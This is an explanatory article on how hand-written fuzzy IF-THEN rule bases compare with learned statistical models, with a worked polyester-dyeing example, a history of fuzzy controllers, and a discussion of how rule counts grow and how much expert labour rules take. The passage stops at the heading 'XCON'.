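# Hand-written fuzzy rules and learned statistical models compared

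## What is a fuzzy rule base, and how does it differ from a learned model?

A fuzzy rule base is a set of IF-THEN rules over vague terms, such as "if the temperature is high and the concentration is high, then the colour is very strong", together with a numerical meaning for each term. Someone who knows the task usually writes it. A computer takes exact measurements, works out how far each rule applies to them, and returns an exact answer. A learned statistical model also turns measurements into an answer, but an algorithm sets the numbers inside the model by adjusting them until the outputs are close to recorded examples. Engineers use both to control machines and to predict the results of industrial processes.

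The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh worked out the mathematics underlying fuzzy rules in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), and control engineers took it up in the 1970s. Experts wrote the rules at first, but much of the field has since moved to extracting them from data, as Hüllermeier recounts in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017). Fuzzy rules and learned models are therefore not entirely separate categories, because an algorithm can also produce a fuzzy rule base.

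### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

A fuzzy set contains a thing to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or does not. The curve that gives this degree for every input value is the set's membership function. One of Zadeh's examples was the set of numbers much greater than 1. He gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95, and 500 a degree of 1. He noted that such a description is precise but subjective. Another person could draw a different curve without being wrong. Babuška (2010), in *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, a course book from Delft, goes further and calls the choice of curve in engineering applications "rather arbitrary".

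Triangles and trapezoids are common shapes. So is the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which needs only a centre *m* and a width *s*:

μ(x) = exp( −(x − m)² / 2s² )

The degree is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 one width away and about 0.14 two widths away. Neighbouring sets normally overlap, so one value can belong to several of them. In Babuška's example, 20 °C is a high temperature to degree 0.4 and a medium one to degree 0.2. Because of this overlap, the output of a fuzzy system changes gradually from one rule's conclusion to the next instead of jumping.

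### Rules and firing strengths

A membership function gives the degree to which each condition in a rule, such as "temperature is high", holds. Most rules have more than one condition, so they need an operation to combine the degrees of conditions joined by AND. Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets by the minimum of their degrees, and he also described a product. If one condition holds to degree 0.8 and another to degree 0.3, the minimum gives 0.3 and the product gives 0.24.

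The minimum and the product both agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1, and neither result falls when one of the degrees rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* treats them as two members of a larger family of possible ANDs, the t-norms. They differ when degrees lie between 0 and 1. The minimum depends only on the least satisfied condition, so joining a condition to itself changes nothing, while the product gets lower with every partly satisfied condition.

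The number that comes out is the rule's firing strength, the degree to which the current inputs satisfy its IF part.

### Why a membership degree is not a probability

Degrees of membership and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, and people often confuse them. Suppose the thermometer in a dye bath reads exactly 123 °C. The temperature is certain, but the bath is only partly "high" as dyers use the word. UCGIS, a consortium of universities working on geographic information science, makes the same distinction between probability, which quantifies how likely an event is, and fuzzy logic, which addresses the degree to which an observation belongs to a vaguely defined set. Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

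Fuzzy logic also differs from probability in its arithmetic. It computes the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, while the probability of both also depends on how often they occur together. If rain and strong wind each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0, when they never coincide, to 0.5, when they always do. Taking the minimum, a common fuzzy rule for "and", gives 0.5 in every case. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, conclude from this that degrees of truth cannot be probabilities or degrees of belief.

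A rule firing at 0.3 does not have a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the rule base does not give a margin of error for its final output.

### From firing strengths to one number

Fuzzy systems come in two main types, which differ in what stands after THEN.

In a Mamdani system the conclusion is itself a fuzzy set, as in "the yield is high". The form takes its name from a 1975 experiment. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of the original paper, describe how they converted a human operator's rules for a model steam engine into an automatic controller. The computation has four steps:

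1. Find the firing strength of every rule.
2. Cut off the top of each rule's output set at the height of its firing strength.
3. Lay the clipped sets over one another and keep the highest degree at each point, which leaves one merged shape.
4. Reduce the shape to a single number.

That last step is called defuzzification, and the usual method takes the shape's centre of gravity. Babuška gives an example using a burner's heating power. The merged set has degrees 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 at powers of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 watts. The sum of each power times its degree, divided by the sum of the degrees, is 187.5 / 2.6, or about 72 watts.

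Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, put a formula in place of the fuzzy conclusion. A rule in a Takagi-Sugeno system has the form

IF x₁ is A₁ AND x₂ is A₂ THEN z = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

and the output of the whole system is the average of the rules' results, weighted by their firing strengths:

y = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

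Here w is a rule's firing strength, z is the value of its formula for the current inputs, and K is the number of rules. The calculation takes little computation because it doesn't need a merged shape. Each rule describes a straight line (or a flat plane, with more inputs) that holds in one region, and the weights blend the lines where the regions overlap. Babuška shows this on a curve that runs straight, bends upwards and then runs straight again. An algorithm produced four rules from 50 noisy samples. One was "if x is C₄, then y = 0.26x + 8.15", and the true line in that region was y = 0.25x + 8.25.

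The formula after THEN may also be a constant. Replacing each output set with its centre turns a Mamdani system into this simpler kind. MathWorks' *Mamdani and Sugeno Fuzzy Inference Systems*, the manual for a commercial fuzzy-logic package, warns that this loses whatever information the shapes of the output sets contained.

### A worked example: dyeing polyester

*Comparing Methods for Knowledge-Driven and Data-Driven Fuzzy Modeling*, by Nasiri, Hüllermeier and colleagues, presents a rule base small enough to work through by hand. The rules predict how strongly polyester takes up a dye called C.I. Disperse Blue 266. Polyester fibre is compact and hard for dye to penetrate, so dyers work at temperatures up to about 130 °C. The inputs are the temperature, the dyeing time and the dye concentration as a percentage of the fibre's weight. The output, K/S, is the ratio of the light the fabric absorbs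 to the light it scatters, and it rises as the colour deepens.

All the fuzzy sets are Gaussian. The table gives the centre and width of each input set, followed by the degree of membership for a bath at 123 °C, a time of 24 minutes and a concentration of 5.86 per cent.

| Term | Temperature (°C) | Time (minutes) | Concentration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | centre 100, width 7.8: **0.013** | centre 13.1, width 14.2: **0.745** | centre 0.30, width 1.00: **0.0000002** |
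| Medium | centre 117, width 3.0: **0.135** | no such set | centre 3.38, width 0.89: **0.021** |
| High | centre 129, width 4.0: **0.325** | centre 44.4, width 11.7: **0.219** | centre 5.86, width 1.33: **1** |

The three temperature degrees add up to 0.473. Probabilities of three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes would have to add up to 1.

Next come the eight rules, with the minimum for AND. The last column gives the centre of the output set that each rule names.

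| Rule | IF | Firing strength | THEN K/S is | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature low, time low, concentration low | 0.0000002 | very low | 0 |
| 2 | temperature medium, concentration high | 0.135 | high | 19.3 |
| 3 | temperature high, concentration low | 0.0000002 | medium | 12.8 |
| 4 | temperature low, time high, concentration low | 0.0000002 | very low | 0 |
| 5 | temperature high, concentration high | 0.325 | very high | 29.8 |
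| 6 | temperature medium, time low, concentration high | 0.135 | medium | 12.8 |
| 7 | temperature medium, time high, concentration high | 0.135 | high | 19.3 |
| 8 | temperature low, time low, concentration high | 0.013 | low | 4.11 |

Rules 1, 3 and 4 need a low concentration and drop out. That leaves five rules that matter, though rule 8 barely does. The weighted average of the centres is

(0.135 × 19.3 + 0.325 × 29.8 + 0.135 × 12.8 + 0.135 × 19.3 + 0.013 × 4.11) / 0.744 ≈ 22.4

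A fabric with a K/S of 22.4 is deeply coloured and reflects roughly 2 per cent of the light at the measured wavelength.

The dyeing time does not affect this result. Rules 6, 7 and 8 all include a condition on time, but temperature is the weakest condition in each, and the minimum depends only on the weakest condition. Leaving the fabric in for 30 minutes instead of 24 would still give 22.4. Using the product for AND instead of the minimum would give 23.6 at 24 minutes and 24.1 at 30.

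Averaging the centres also simplifies full Mamdani inference in two ways. First, it counts the conclusion "high" twice because rules 2 and 7 both reach it, whereas the merged shape in a Mamdani system would contain it once. Counting it once changes the output to 23.1. Second, the average ignores the widths of the output sets. "Very high" has a width of 3.5 and "high" has a width of 1.86, so "very high" would take up far more of the merged shape. Babuška gives an intermediate formula that counts each conclusion once and weights it by the area of its set, which gives 25.5 here.

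The same eight rules, with the same curves, can thus give answers from about 22 to 25. Nasiri and colleagues treat Mamdani inference as common knowledge and do not specify its operators, which is normal in the field. The expert's rules determine only part of the model. Hüllermeier lists what else must be specified: a fuzzy set for every term, an operation for AND and for THEN, an inference procedure and a method of defuzzification. Someone has to choose each of these, and a dyer has no particular reason to prefer the minimum to the product.

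### What a learned model is

A learned model starts with a collection of examples. For Blue 266, Nasiri and colleagues had 120 dyed samples, one for every combination of five concentrations, six temperatures and four dyeing times, each with its measured K/S.

The builder first picks a structure, which amounts to a formula with blanks in it. The blanks are the parameters. A very simple choice would be

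K/S = a + b × temperature + c × time + d × concentration

with four parameters. A loss then expresses in one number how badly the formula misses the examples. For numerical outputs the usual loss is the mean squared error, the average over all examples of (prediction − measurement)². Training is the search for parameter values that make the loss small. For a linear formula, algebra finds the best values directly. Most other structures need an algorithm that improves the parameters step by step.

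A tree ensemble is one such structure, and it combines many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. It might first separate samples above 117.5 °C from the rest, then split the hotter group at a concentration of 2.25 per cent. Each route through the tree ends in a number, typically the average K/S of the training samples that followed it. The algorithm chooses each test to lower the loss as much as possible. A random forest averages trees grown on different random draws from the data. Boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. A tree's thresholds are sharp, unlike the gradual borders of a fuzzy set, so a single tree can give quite different answers for baths at 117.4 and 117.6 °C. Averaging over many trees makes this jump smaller.

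A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A network for the dyeing task with ten units in its middle layer would have 51 parameters: 30 weights and ten offsets going into that layer, then ten weights and one offset going out. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. According to Babuška, the information in a fuzzy system is explicit in the rules, while in a network it is implicit in the weights; in the dyeing network, none of the 51 parameters stands for "high temperature".

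A model can have a low loss on its training examples and still do badly on other cases. A model with a flexible structure can overfit, meaning that it reproduces the accidents of its training data, including measurement errors. Builders check for this with held-out data, which the training algorithm never receives. They want to know how well the model generalises to cases that played no part in building it.

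In *Fuzzy Pattern Trees as an Alternative to Rule-based Fuzzy Systems*, Nasiri, Fober and colleagues trained several models on 20 to 100 of the 120 samples for each of six dyes and tested them on the rest, repeating this 200 times with new random draws. Two of the models were ordinary regression formulas, one linear and one quadratic. A quadratic formula includes the linear one as a special case, so with least-squares fitting it always matches the training samples at least as well. But with only 20 training samples, it did worse on the held-out samples for all six dyes, although the difference was negligible for Blue 266. With 60 training samples, the extra flexibility helped on Blue 266, where the quadratic formula's typical error fell from 3.93 to 3.34 units of K/S, compared with 3.53 for the linear formula. On the two yellow dyes, the quadratic formula was still clearly worse with 60 samples.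 A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the formula has only about ten parameters.

Babuška describes a general trade-off in which a richer structure can approximate more complicated functions but generalises worse. This works as a rule of thumb for small data sets, but very large neural networks often generalise well even with more parameters than training examples.

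### Form and origin

The comparison so far has been between a hand-written rule base and models made of fitted weights. These differ both in form (rules over named terms or numerical weights) and in origin (written by a person or fitted to data by an algorithm). Models exist with each of the four combinations of form and origin.

| | Written by a person | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | The eight dyeing rules | Takagi-Sugeno rules that an algorithm derived from the dyed samples; a single decision tree |
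| **Weights** | A points score whose weights a committee has agreed on | Linear regression; a neural network |

Fitted rules can look just like hand-written ones. Nasiri and colleagues also ran a learning algorithm on the Blue 266 samples, and it returned 13 Takagi-Sugeno rules with Gaussian sets. The top temperature set, labelled "high", is centred at 130 °C with a width of 0.3. A bath at 129 °C, the centre of "high" in the expert's version, has a membership of less than 0.01 in the fitted set, so a dyer would not recognise this meaning of "high". The laboratory had dyed samples at 125 and 130 °C but at no temperature in between, so the narrow curve did not conflict with any of the samples.

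Readers therefore need to check which cell an argument for "fuzzy rules" belongs to. The claim that rules capture an expert's knowledge concerns the upper left cell, while the claim that fuzzy systems can match data closely concerns fitted rules, which may bear little resemblance to anything an expert would say.

Neither distinction is perfectly sharp. In form, Hüllermeier points out that a Takagi-Sugeno system with Gaussian sets is more or less equivalent to a radial basis function network, a standard type of neural network. The same function can therefore be described as rules or as a network, and the rule description is useful only as long as people share an understanding of its terms. Tree ensembles are also hard to classify. Every path through every tree is an IF-THEN rule with sharp conditions, but the ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so no single rule accounts for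 the answer. In use, the ensemble behaves more like a large set of weights.

Whether a model is hand-written or learned is also a matter of degree. The expert who wrote the eight dyeing rules drew on both the chemistry of the fibre and the behaviour of the 120 samples of Blue 266. Those samples were therefore not strictly held-out data, even though no algorithm tuned the rules to them. Other models deliberately combine expert rules with learning. In the later study by Nasiri and colleagues, an expert designed a model for several of the dyes as a small tree of fuzzy conditions, which required a high temperature and a high weighted mean of concentration and time. The expert specified that concentration must weigh more than time, and an algorithm found the actual weights from the data.

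## Where have hand-written fuzzy rules worked, and what limits their size?

The first fuzzy controller came out of a failed machine-learning experiment. Mamdani and Assilian wanted a program that would learn to run a small steam engine. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, recount that the program started with no knowledge of the engine and had still not learned to control it when the water ran out. Gaines had worked around a similar problem in simulations by giving the learner a rough strategy to start from. Mamdani and Assilian did the same, using a human operator's verbal strategy written as fuzzy rules.

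The example rule in Gaines and Shaw uses the error in steam pressure, and the change in that error, to set a change in heat. It cuts the heat sharply if the pressure is far too high and not already falling fairly fast. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) describes the program as an interpreter that applied such rules while the engine ran.

The rules were meant as a starting point for a learning program, but they controlled the engine well on their own. According to Gaines and Shaw, the rules compared favourably with a tuned PID controller, the standard industrial type, which computes its output from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. Starting from the rules, the learning program found only worse strategies. Mamdani and Assilian called the result "far better than expected". The result is weak evidence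 against learned models in general, because the learning program dated from the early 1970s and had to practise on one real engine with a limited supply of water.

### Kilns and trains

Cement kilns were among the first industrial uses of hand-written fuzzy rules. A kiln is a long rotating furnace whose behaviour is hard to describe with equations. The first attempts at computer control relied on mathematical models of the kiln. The patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* describes these attempts as rather disappointing, and none reached the market. From the mid-1970s, engineers tried writing down kiln operators' experience as fuzzy rules instead, and Holmblad and Østergaard described this approach in 1982. Lee's survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) dates Østergaard's work on kilns and heat exchangers to 1977.

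Some of this knowledge was already written as rules, as in the training manual for lime kiln operators that Gaines and Shaw reproduce in part. If the temperature in the burning zone is slightly low, the operator should increase the fuel and the fan speed. If it is drastically low, the operator should reduce the fuel and slow the kiln down. The right change in fuel reverses direction as the temperature falls. A formula that multiplies the temperature error by a constant cannot express this reversal, which takes only two rules.

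Rule-based kiln control became a commercial product. Haspel (1992) reports in *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* that LINKman, which grew out of work at the cement maker Blue Circle, was running in 42 plants and saving substantial amounts of fuel. Learned models have since been used for the same job. A trade magazine article, World Cement's *high level control in cement production* (2020), describes a German system from 2001 that combined machine learning with a self-adapting predictive model and ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without human intervention. Larger suppliers followed with model-based controllers. According to the article, many companies later returned to fuzzy control because it was more robust, but kept predictive models for estimating quantities that are hard to measure.

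Train control was another early use. *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002) presents a controller that stops a train using rules based on a skilled driver's experience, though Lee's survey dates the work to 1983. The controller predicts the result of each available command and applies the rules to those predictions. The rules have to balance safety, passenger comfort and stopping accuracy. The subway in Sendai, Japan, has used fuzzy control in its automatic trains since 1987, and *Application of Fuzzy Theory for a Real System* (Yasunobu, 1988) covers that installation.

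### A controller from 2026

Engineers still write small fuzzy controllers by hand. Maratuly, Shamoi and Samigulin (2026), in *Fuzzy Expert System for the Process of Collecting and Purifying Acidic Water*, built one for a tank that separates oil from sour water, a corrosive by-product of oil processing. The pressure in the tank should stay between 4 and 6 bar, ideally at 5. The only input is the pressure error, which is the desired pressure minus the current one, and the outputs are the positions of two valves. Experts wrote five rules:

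| Pressure error | Situation | Valve letting gas in | Valve letting gas out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | pressure far too low | fully open | fully closed |
| Positive | pressure too low | mostly open | fully closed |
| Almost absent | pressure about right | fully closed | mostly closed |
| Negative | pressure too high | fully closed | mostly open |
| Very negative | pressure far too high | fully closed | fully open |

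Maratuly and colleagues tested the controller on a simulation based on the documents of a plant in Kazakhstan. They did 105 runs, combining 21 starting pressures with five methods of defuzzification. In a separate real-time test that started at about 9.5 bar, the centre-of-gravity method and a similar method that divides the merged shape into two equal areas both brought the pressure to within about 1 per cent of the target. With the other three methods, which take a point from the highest part of the shape, the pressure kept oscillating around 5 bar.

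This is probably because the highest part of the shape comes from the strongest rule alone. When the pressure moves from one rule's range into the next, the valves jump to a new position instead of moving gradually, and their half-second delay makes each correction late. The experts' five rules were the same in every run, but whether the controller was stable depended on a choice that isn't part of the rules.

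### Elkan's explanation

By the early 1990s fuzzy controllers had also reached consumer goods, including camcorders and the automatic transmission of the Honda Accord, but many logicians still rejected fuzzy logic. The computer scientist Charles Elkan saw this as a paradox, and in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993) he asked which features of the controllers made them work. A magazine for AI researchers printed a revised version under the same title a year later, with replies from both sides (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994).

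Elkan found that nearly all the controllers in use shared the same features. They typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule used another rule's conclusion as a condition. Each rule linked sensor readings directly to the setting of a valve or motor, without any deeper account of how the machine worked. Engineers or learning algorithms had tuned the numbers in the rules, so many of the controllers cited as successes of hand-written rules were partly fitted.

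Elkan argued that these features made the controllers easy to improve. Someone who sees only that a system performs badly has to work out which part to change, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A controller with few rules has few parts to consider. Because the rules are not chained, changing one has only local effects, and because the numbers are continuous, a small adjustment makes a small difference. None of this requires fuzzy logic, and Elkan expected that other kinds of rules with adjustable numbers would have worked as well.

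He found much less success in larger reasoning tasks, such as diagnosis or scheduling. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of an expert system in actual use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to handle uncertainty. He illustrates the problem with a melon. Suppose the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Fuzzy AND takes the minimum, so the evidence for "watermelon" has strength 0.5. But the two clues support each other, so the right answer is above 0.5. A fixed formula for AND doesn't take that background knowledge into account.

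Elkan therefore expected larger fuzzy systems to have the known problems of other rule-based programs. They become expensive to maintain, a missing condition can produce a wrong conclusion, and long chains of inference are hard to keep consistent.

### The collapse theorem

Elkan also offered a mathematical argument, which drew most of the anger. Write t(A) for the degree to which a statement A is true. The theorem assumes that

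1. t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B);
2. t(A or B) is the larger of the two;
3. t(not A) = 1 − t(A);
4. logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth.

It then takes two expressions that both mean "if A, then B" in ordinary logic:

not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

If fuzzy logic has to treat these as equivalent for all statements A and B, then t(B) must always equal either t(A) or 1 − t(A), so the system can have at most two degrees of truth.

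For example, let t(A) be 0.2 and t(B) be 0.4. The first expression is then 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, and the second is max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. The fourth assumption requires the two values to be equal, so no two statements can have these degrees of truth. Elkan's proof excludes all other such pairs in the same way.

Zadeh replied that the choice of expressions already implied the conclusion. The first can be rewritten as "not A or B" without changing its value in fuzzy logic. Reaching the second from there requires the added condition "B or not B". In ordinary logic that condition is always true and changes nothing. In fuzzy logic, with B at 0.4, it is true only to degree 0.6, which produces the 0.6 above. Fuzzy logic gives up the law that every statement is either true or false, so the two expressions were never equivalent in it. Klir and Yuan argued similarly in the same exchange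 that adding requirements that don't belong to a system makes any system more restricted. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, later gave much simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims about fuzzy logic were unwarranted.

Elkan answered that a programmer might naturally use the equivalence, perhaps by accident, when rewriting a set of rules more compactly. The warning is fair, because two rule bases that are equivalent in ordinary logic can give different outputs in a fuzzy system. But it does not show that fuzzy logic collapses, and Elkan agreed that the theorem did no harm to existing controllers, whose designers do not reason formally about their rules.

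### Is the small size a strength?

The argument about size was harder to dismiss. Hamid Berenji, who worked on intelligent control at NASA, replied that controllers have few rules because the rules are fuzzy. Each fuzzy set covers a wide range of values, and the system fills in the cases between the rules. He also pointed to newer controllers that did chain their rules, feeding the results of one level into the next, such as one for a helicopter.

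Mamdani thought that Elkan had misunderstood what an application can prove. A good controller neither confirms nor refutes fuzzy logic as a theory, just as working logic circuits do not show that Boole was right about human thought. He thought fuzzy controllers had succeeded for a practical reason: changing one fuzzy rule alters the response only in the region that the rule covers, whereas changing one setting of a PID controller alters its response everywhere.

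In his closing reply to his critics, Elkan accepted that interpolating between rules is a real advantage, but he doubted that it could reduce the knowledge needed for a complicated task with many inputs by more than a factor of about ten compared with other approaches. He also rejected most of the expert systems his critics had listed as counterexamples. Cadiag-2, a medical program Zadeh had cited, was still in clinical trials.

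### The debate between Athans and Zadeh

In 1998, Zadeh and his close friend Michael Athans, who had made his name in optimal control, publicly debated whether fuzzy control is better than conventional control. Abramovitch (1999) reports the debate in *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate*. He was not a neutral observer, since he had looked into fuzzy control for disk drives some years earlier and decided against it.

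Athans attacked both main types of fuzzy system. He said that Mamdani's type copies a human controller, and that nobody would have needed control theory if humans were good at controlling machines. The designer also starts without an explicit model of the machine, which makes it hard to tell whether the result will be stable. The second type, Takagi-Sugeno controllers, often blends several conventional controllers. Athans claimed that most forms of gain scheduling, an established way of adjusting a controller's settings as operating conditions change, would do this better.

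Zadeh was interested in replacing human skills such as parking a car, for which nobody starts with equations, whereas conventional control mostly keeps a quantity at a set value. He presented fuzzy control as an addition to conventional methods and cited the growing number of papers and applications. Abramovitch was unimpressed by the number of papers. He also objected to Zadeh's claim that people drive without measurement or computation, arguing that drivers measure speed and position with their eyes and force with their hands.

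During the panel, Karl Åström asked Zadeh if he really believed that engineers could design effective controllers without differential equations. Zadeh answered that designers do have a model, but a fuzzy one in their head. Reza Langari asked Athans to grant that fuzzy rules at least give people a transparent way to approach control problems. Athans said that this might be true of simple problems but did not hold for large systems or those with many variables.

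Before the debate, Abramovitch noticed that Zadeh did not intend to contest Athans's main point, that sophisticated conventional control could always beat fuzzy control on a standard control problem. The early successes are compatible with this. The steam engine's rules did well against a PID controller, which is about the simplest conventional design. The kiln rules did well where engineers had no adequate model for designing a better controller. Hand-written rules are most likely to work when engineers lack a good model but have a good operator whose strategy fits into a small number of rules.

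### How the number of rules grows

That last condition is the hardest to meet when there are many inputs. Suppose each input has m fuzzy sets, and each rule names one set for every input. There are m choices for the first input, and each can occur with any of the m choices for the second, which makes m × m combinations. Every further input multiplies the number by m again. Covering every combination of n inputs therefore takes

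m × m × … × m = mⁿ rules.

| Inputs | Rules with 3 sets per input | Rules with 5 sets per input | Most rules firing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | 81 | 625 | 16 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 | 1,024 |

The last column assumes that no value belongs to more than two sets, so that at most 2ⁿ rules apply to any one case.

A controller with fewer than 100 rules can thus cover every combination of at most four inputs with three sets each, or two inputs with five sets each. Some real systems are larger. Batzias, in *Rotary Cement Kiln Control for Reducing NOx Emissions to Atmosphere*, uses five terms for each variable, which gives 5³ = 125 rules. Maratuly and colleagues describe an expert system that recommends one of four methods for extracting more oil from a reservoir, based on properties such as depth, temperature and viscosity. It has more than 600 rules and an error rate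 of 19 per cent, against 34 per cent for a Bayesian model. A rule base of several hundred rules can evidently be useful, but covering every combination of ten inputs with five sets each would take more than 15,000 times as many.

The formula also settles part of the dispute between Berenji and Elkan. Because a fuzzy system interpolates between its rules, it can use fewer sets per input than a table with sharp boundaries. Lowering m this way can greatly reduce the number of rules, but that number still grows exponentially with n.

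Experts often reduce the number of rules by leaving out some combinations. The dyeing example has three sets for temperature, two for time and three for concentration, giving 18 combinations. Its eight rules cover only nine of them, and no rule mentions a medium concentration. The system still produces an answer there, and nothing in the output indicates that a rule is missing. For a bath at 117 °C and 24 minutes, it predicts a K/S of 16.3 at a concentration of 5.86 per cent and 15.0 at 3.38 per cent, the centre of "medium". The amount of dye drops by more than two fifths but the predicted colour hardly changes, because the rules for a high concentration still fire weakly and the weighted average scales their influence back up.

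Hüllermeier traces the problem to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers a small, roughly rectangular block of the input space, and a flat list of rules cannot exploit the fact that some inputs act independently of others. Suppose ten inputs each add a separate contribution to the output. If each contribution is proportional to its input, a linear formula needs 11 numbers. A flat rule base with fuzzy or constant conclusions has to repeat the first input's effect for every combination of the other nine. A single Takagi-Sugeno rule can avoid the repetition in this case by containing the whole linear formula, but someone has to know the coefficients. Hüllermeier notes that modern applications can have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and that methods that work at this scale, such as deep neural networks, build up their answers in layers or use independence between variables.

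### Why universal approximation does not help

Defenders of fuzzy systems sometimes cite the theorem that fuzzy controllers are universal approximators, as Klir and Yuan did in replying to Elkan. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, there is a fuzzy system whose output stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

The theorem guarantees that such a system exists, but not that it is small. If the required accuracy calls for a fuzzy set at every tenth of an input's range, each input needs 11 sets. Two inputs then need 121 rules, four need 14,641 and ten need about 26 billion. Elkan made this reply in 1994 and added that polynomials and neural networks are universal approximators too. For arbitrary functions, the number of parameters a neural network needs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neural networks have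 an advantage when the function has structure they can exploit, as it does in many practical problems. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right rules, so it doesn't help an expert who doesn't know how ten variables interact.

### Splitting the rules into a tree

One way to add structure is to divide a large rule base into several small ones. Hüllermeier gives the example of a function of three inputs that can be written as

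f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z)).

One rule base combines y and z into an intermediate value, and a second combines that value with x. With five sets for every variable, including the intermediate one, this takes 25 + 25 = 50 rules instead of 125. A chain of such two-input rule bases needs (n − 1) × m² rules for n inputs and m sets per variable. For ten inputs and five sets, the total falls from 9,765,625 to 225. A fuzzy controller for the computer game StarCraft has about 150 rules arranged as a tree and would need about 39 million in a flat list.

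The saving assumes that y and z can be combined without knowing x. The first rule base reduces y and z to a single number, so the second has to treat all pairs with the same number alike, whatever the value of x. In the function xy + z, the output depends only on z when x is 0, but on y + z when x is 1. To serve both cases, the intermediate value would have to preserve y and z separately, which a single number with five fuzzy sets cannot do. A split that combines x and y first works here, but the designer has to know this in advance, and some functions have no suitable split.

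The intermediate values can also be hard to interpret. An expert may have a name for some, as a dyer might for the overall severity of a treatment, but others are only by-products of the arithmetic, and nobody has the experience to write rules about them. Splitting also brings back the chains of inference that Elkan's successful controllers avoided, so an error in an early rule base passes into every later one. Hüllermeier wrote in 2017 that hierarchical fuzzy systems were difficult to design, risked making the rules less interpretable and had not been widely adopted.

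## How much expert labour do the rules take?

Someone has to supply the knowledge in a hand-written rule base, whatever its size. In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as diagnosis. They found that getting the knowledge from the specialists took more time than any other part of development, and they called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

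### What experts find hard to state

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, blames the bottleneck on experts who are unavailable, unwilling or unable to put into words everything relevant that they know. An employer can free up an expert's time, but difficulty putting knowledge into words is harder to fix. The pathologists Richards describes would look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, name a few features that supported it. They were justifying a conclusion they had already reached about that case, but a rule also has to hold for cases the expert isn't thinking about.

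In a traditional project, a second specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and turned the answers into rules. Knowledge could get lost at each stage. Experts may be wrong about how they solve a problem or describe it badly, and the engineer may misunderstand the description. Nwana and colleagues, in *Facilitating Development of KBS's*, list the difficulty of reconciling the expert's and the engineer's mental models among the main problems of the field. Some tasks have no expert to interview. *learning linear causal models* gives the example of robots that explore volcanoes or the sea floor, where people have had no chance to become experts.

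The bottleneck is worse for some tasks than for others. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes an informal experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnose four routine conditions. By the end they could agree on draft rule bases, which took nine doctor-days per condition if all of them worked both days. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* reports an evaluation in which experts did much worse, each entering only about five to seven rules. The proposed remedy was to let them give examples instead, because people find examples easier to describe than rules.

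### What a fuzzy system adds to the work

A fuzzy rule base needs everything an ordinary one needs, plus a curve for every term. In the dyeing example, ordinary rules would need two thresholds to separate three classes of temperature, one threshold for time and two for concentration. They would need ten numbers in total, including a value for each of the five classes of colour. The fuzzy version has eight input sets and five output sets, each with a centre and a width, so it needs 26 numbers. Triangles that start and end at their neighbours' peaks would need only the 13 peaks. Someone also has to choose the operation for AND and the method of defuzzification, which determined whether the sour-water controller was stable.

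Experts have little experience to guide many of these choices. A dyer can say that 129 °C is a high temperature, but probably has no view on whether 123 °C is high to degree 0.3 or 0.5. Designers therefore tend to start with a guess and tune it by trial and error.

Tuning is awkward because rules share their sets. Changing one fuzzy rule has only local effects, as Mamdani said, but changing a set affects every rule that uses it. Suppose the fabric from the bath at 123 °C comes out darker than the predicted K/S of 22.4, and the designer widens the set "high temperature" from 4 to 5 degrees. The prediction rises to 23.8. But rule 3, which covers baths with little dye, uses the same set. For a bath at 117 °C with a concentration of 0.30 per cent and the same dyeing time, the prediction rises from 0.8 to 3.0, although nobody had found the old prediction wrong.

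The best records of how much labour rules take come from systems with sharp conditions, not fuzzy ones. Much of what they show should apply to fuzzy rules too, because finding, wording and checking a rule takes effort whether or not its terms are vague. Fuzzy rules also need work on their curves and operators. But most fuzzy controllers have far fewer rules than the systems with good records, so they can still take little labour in total.

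### XCON

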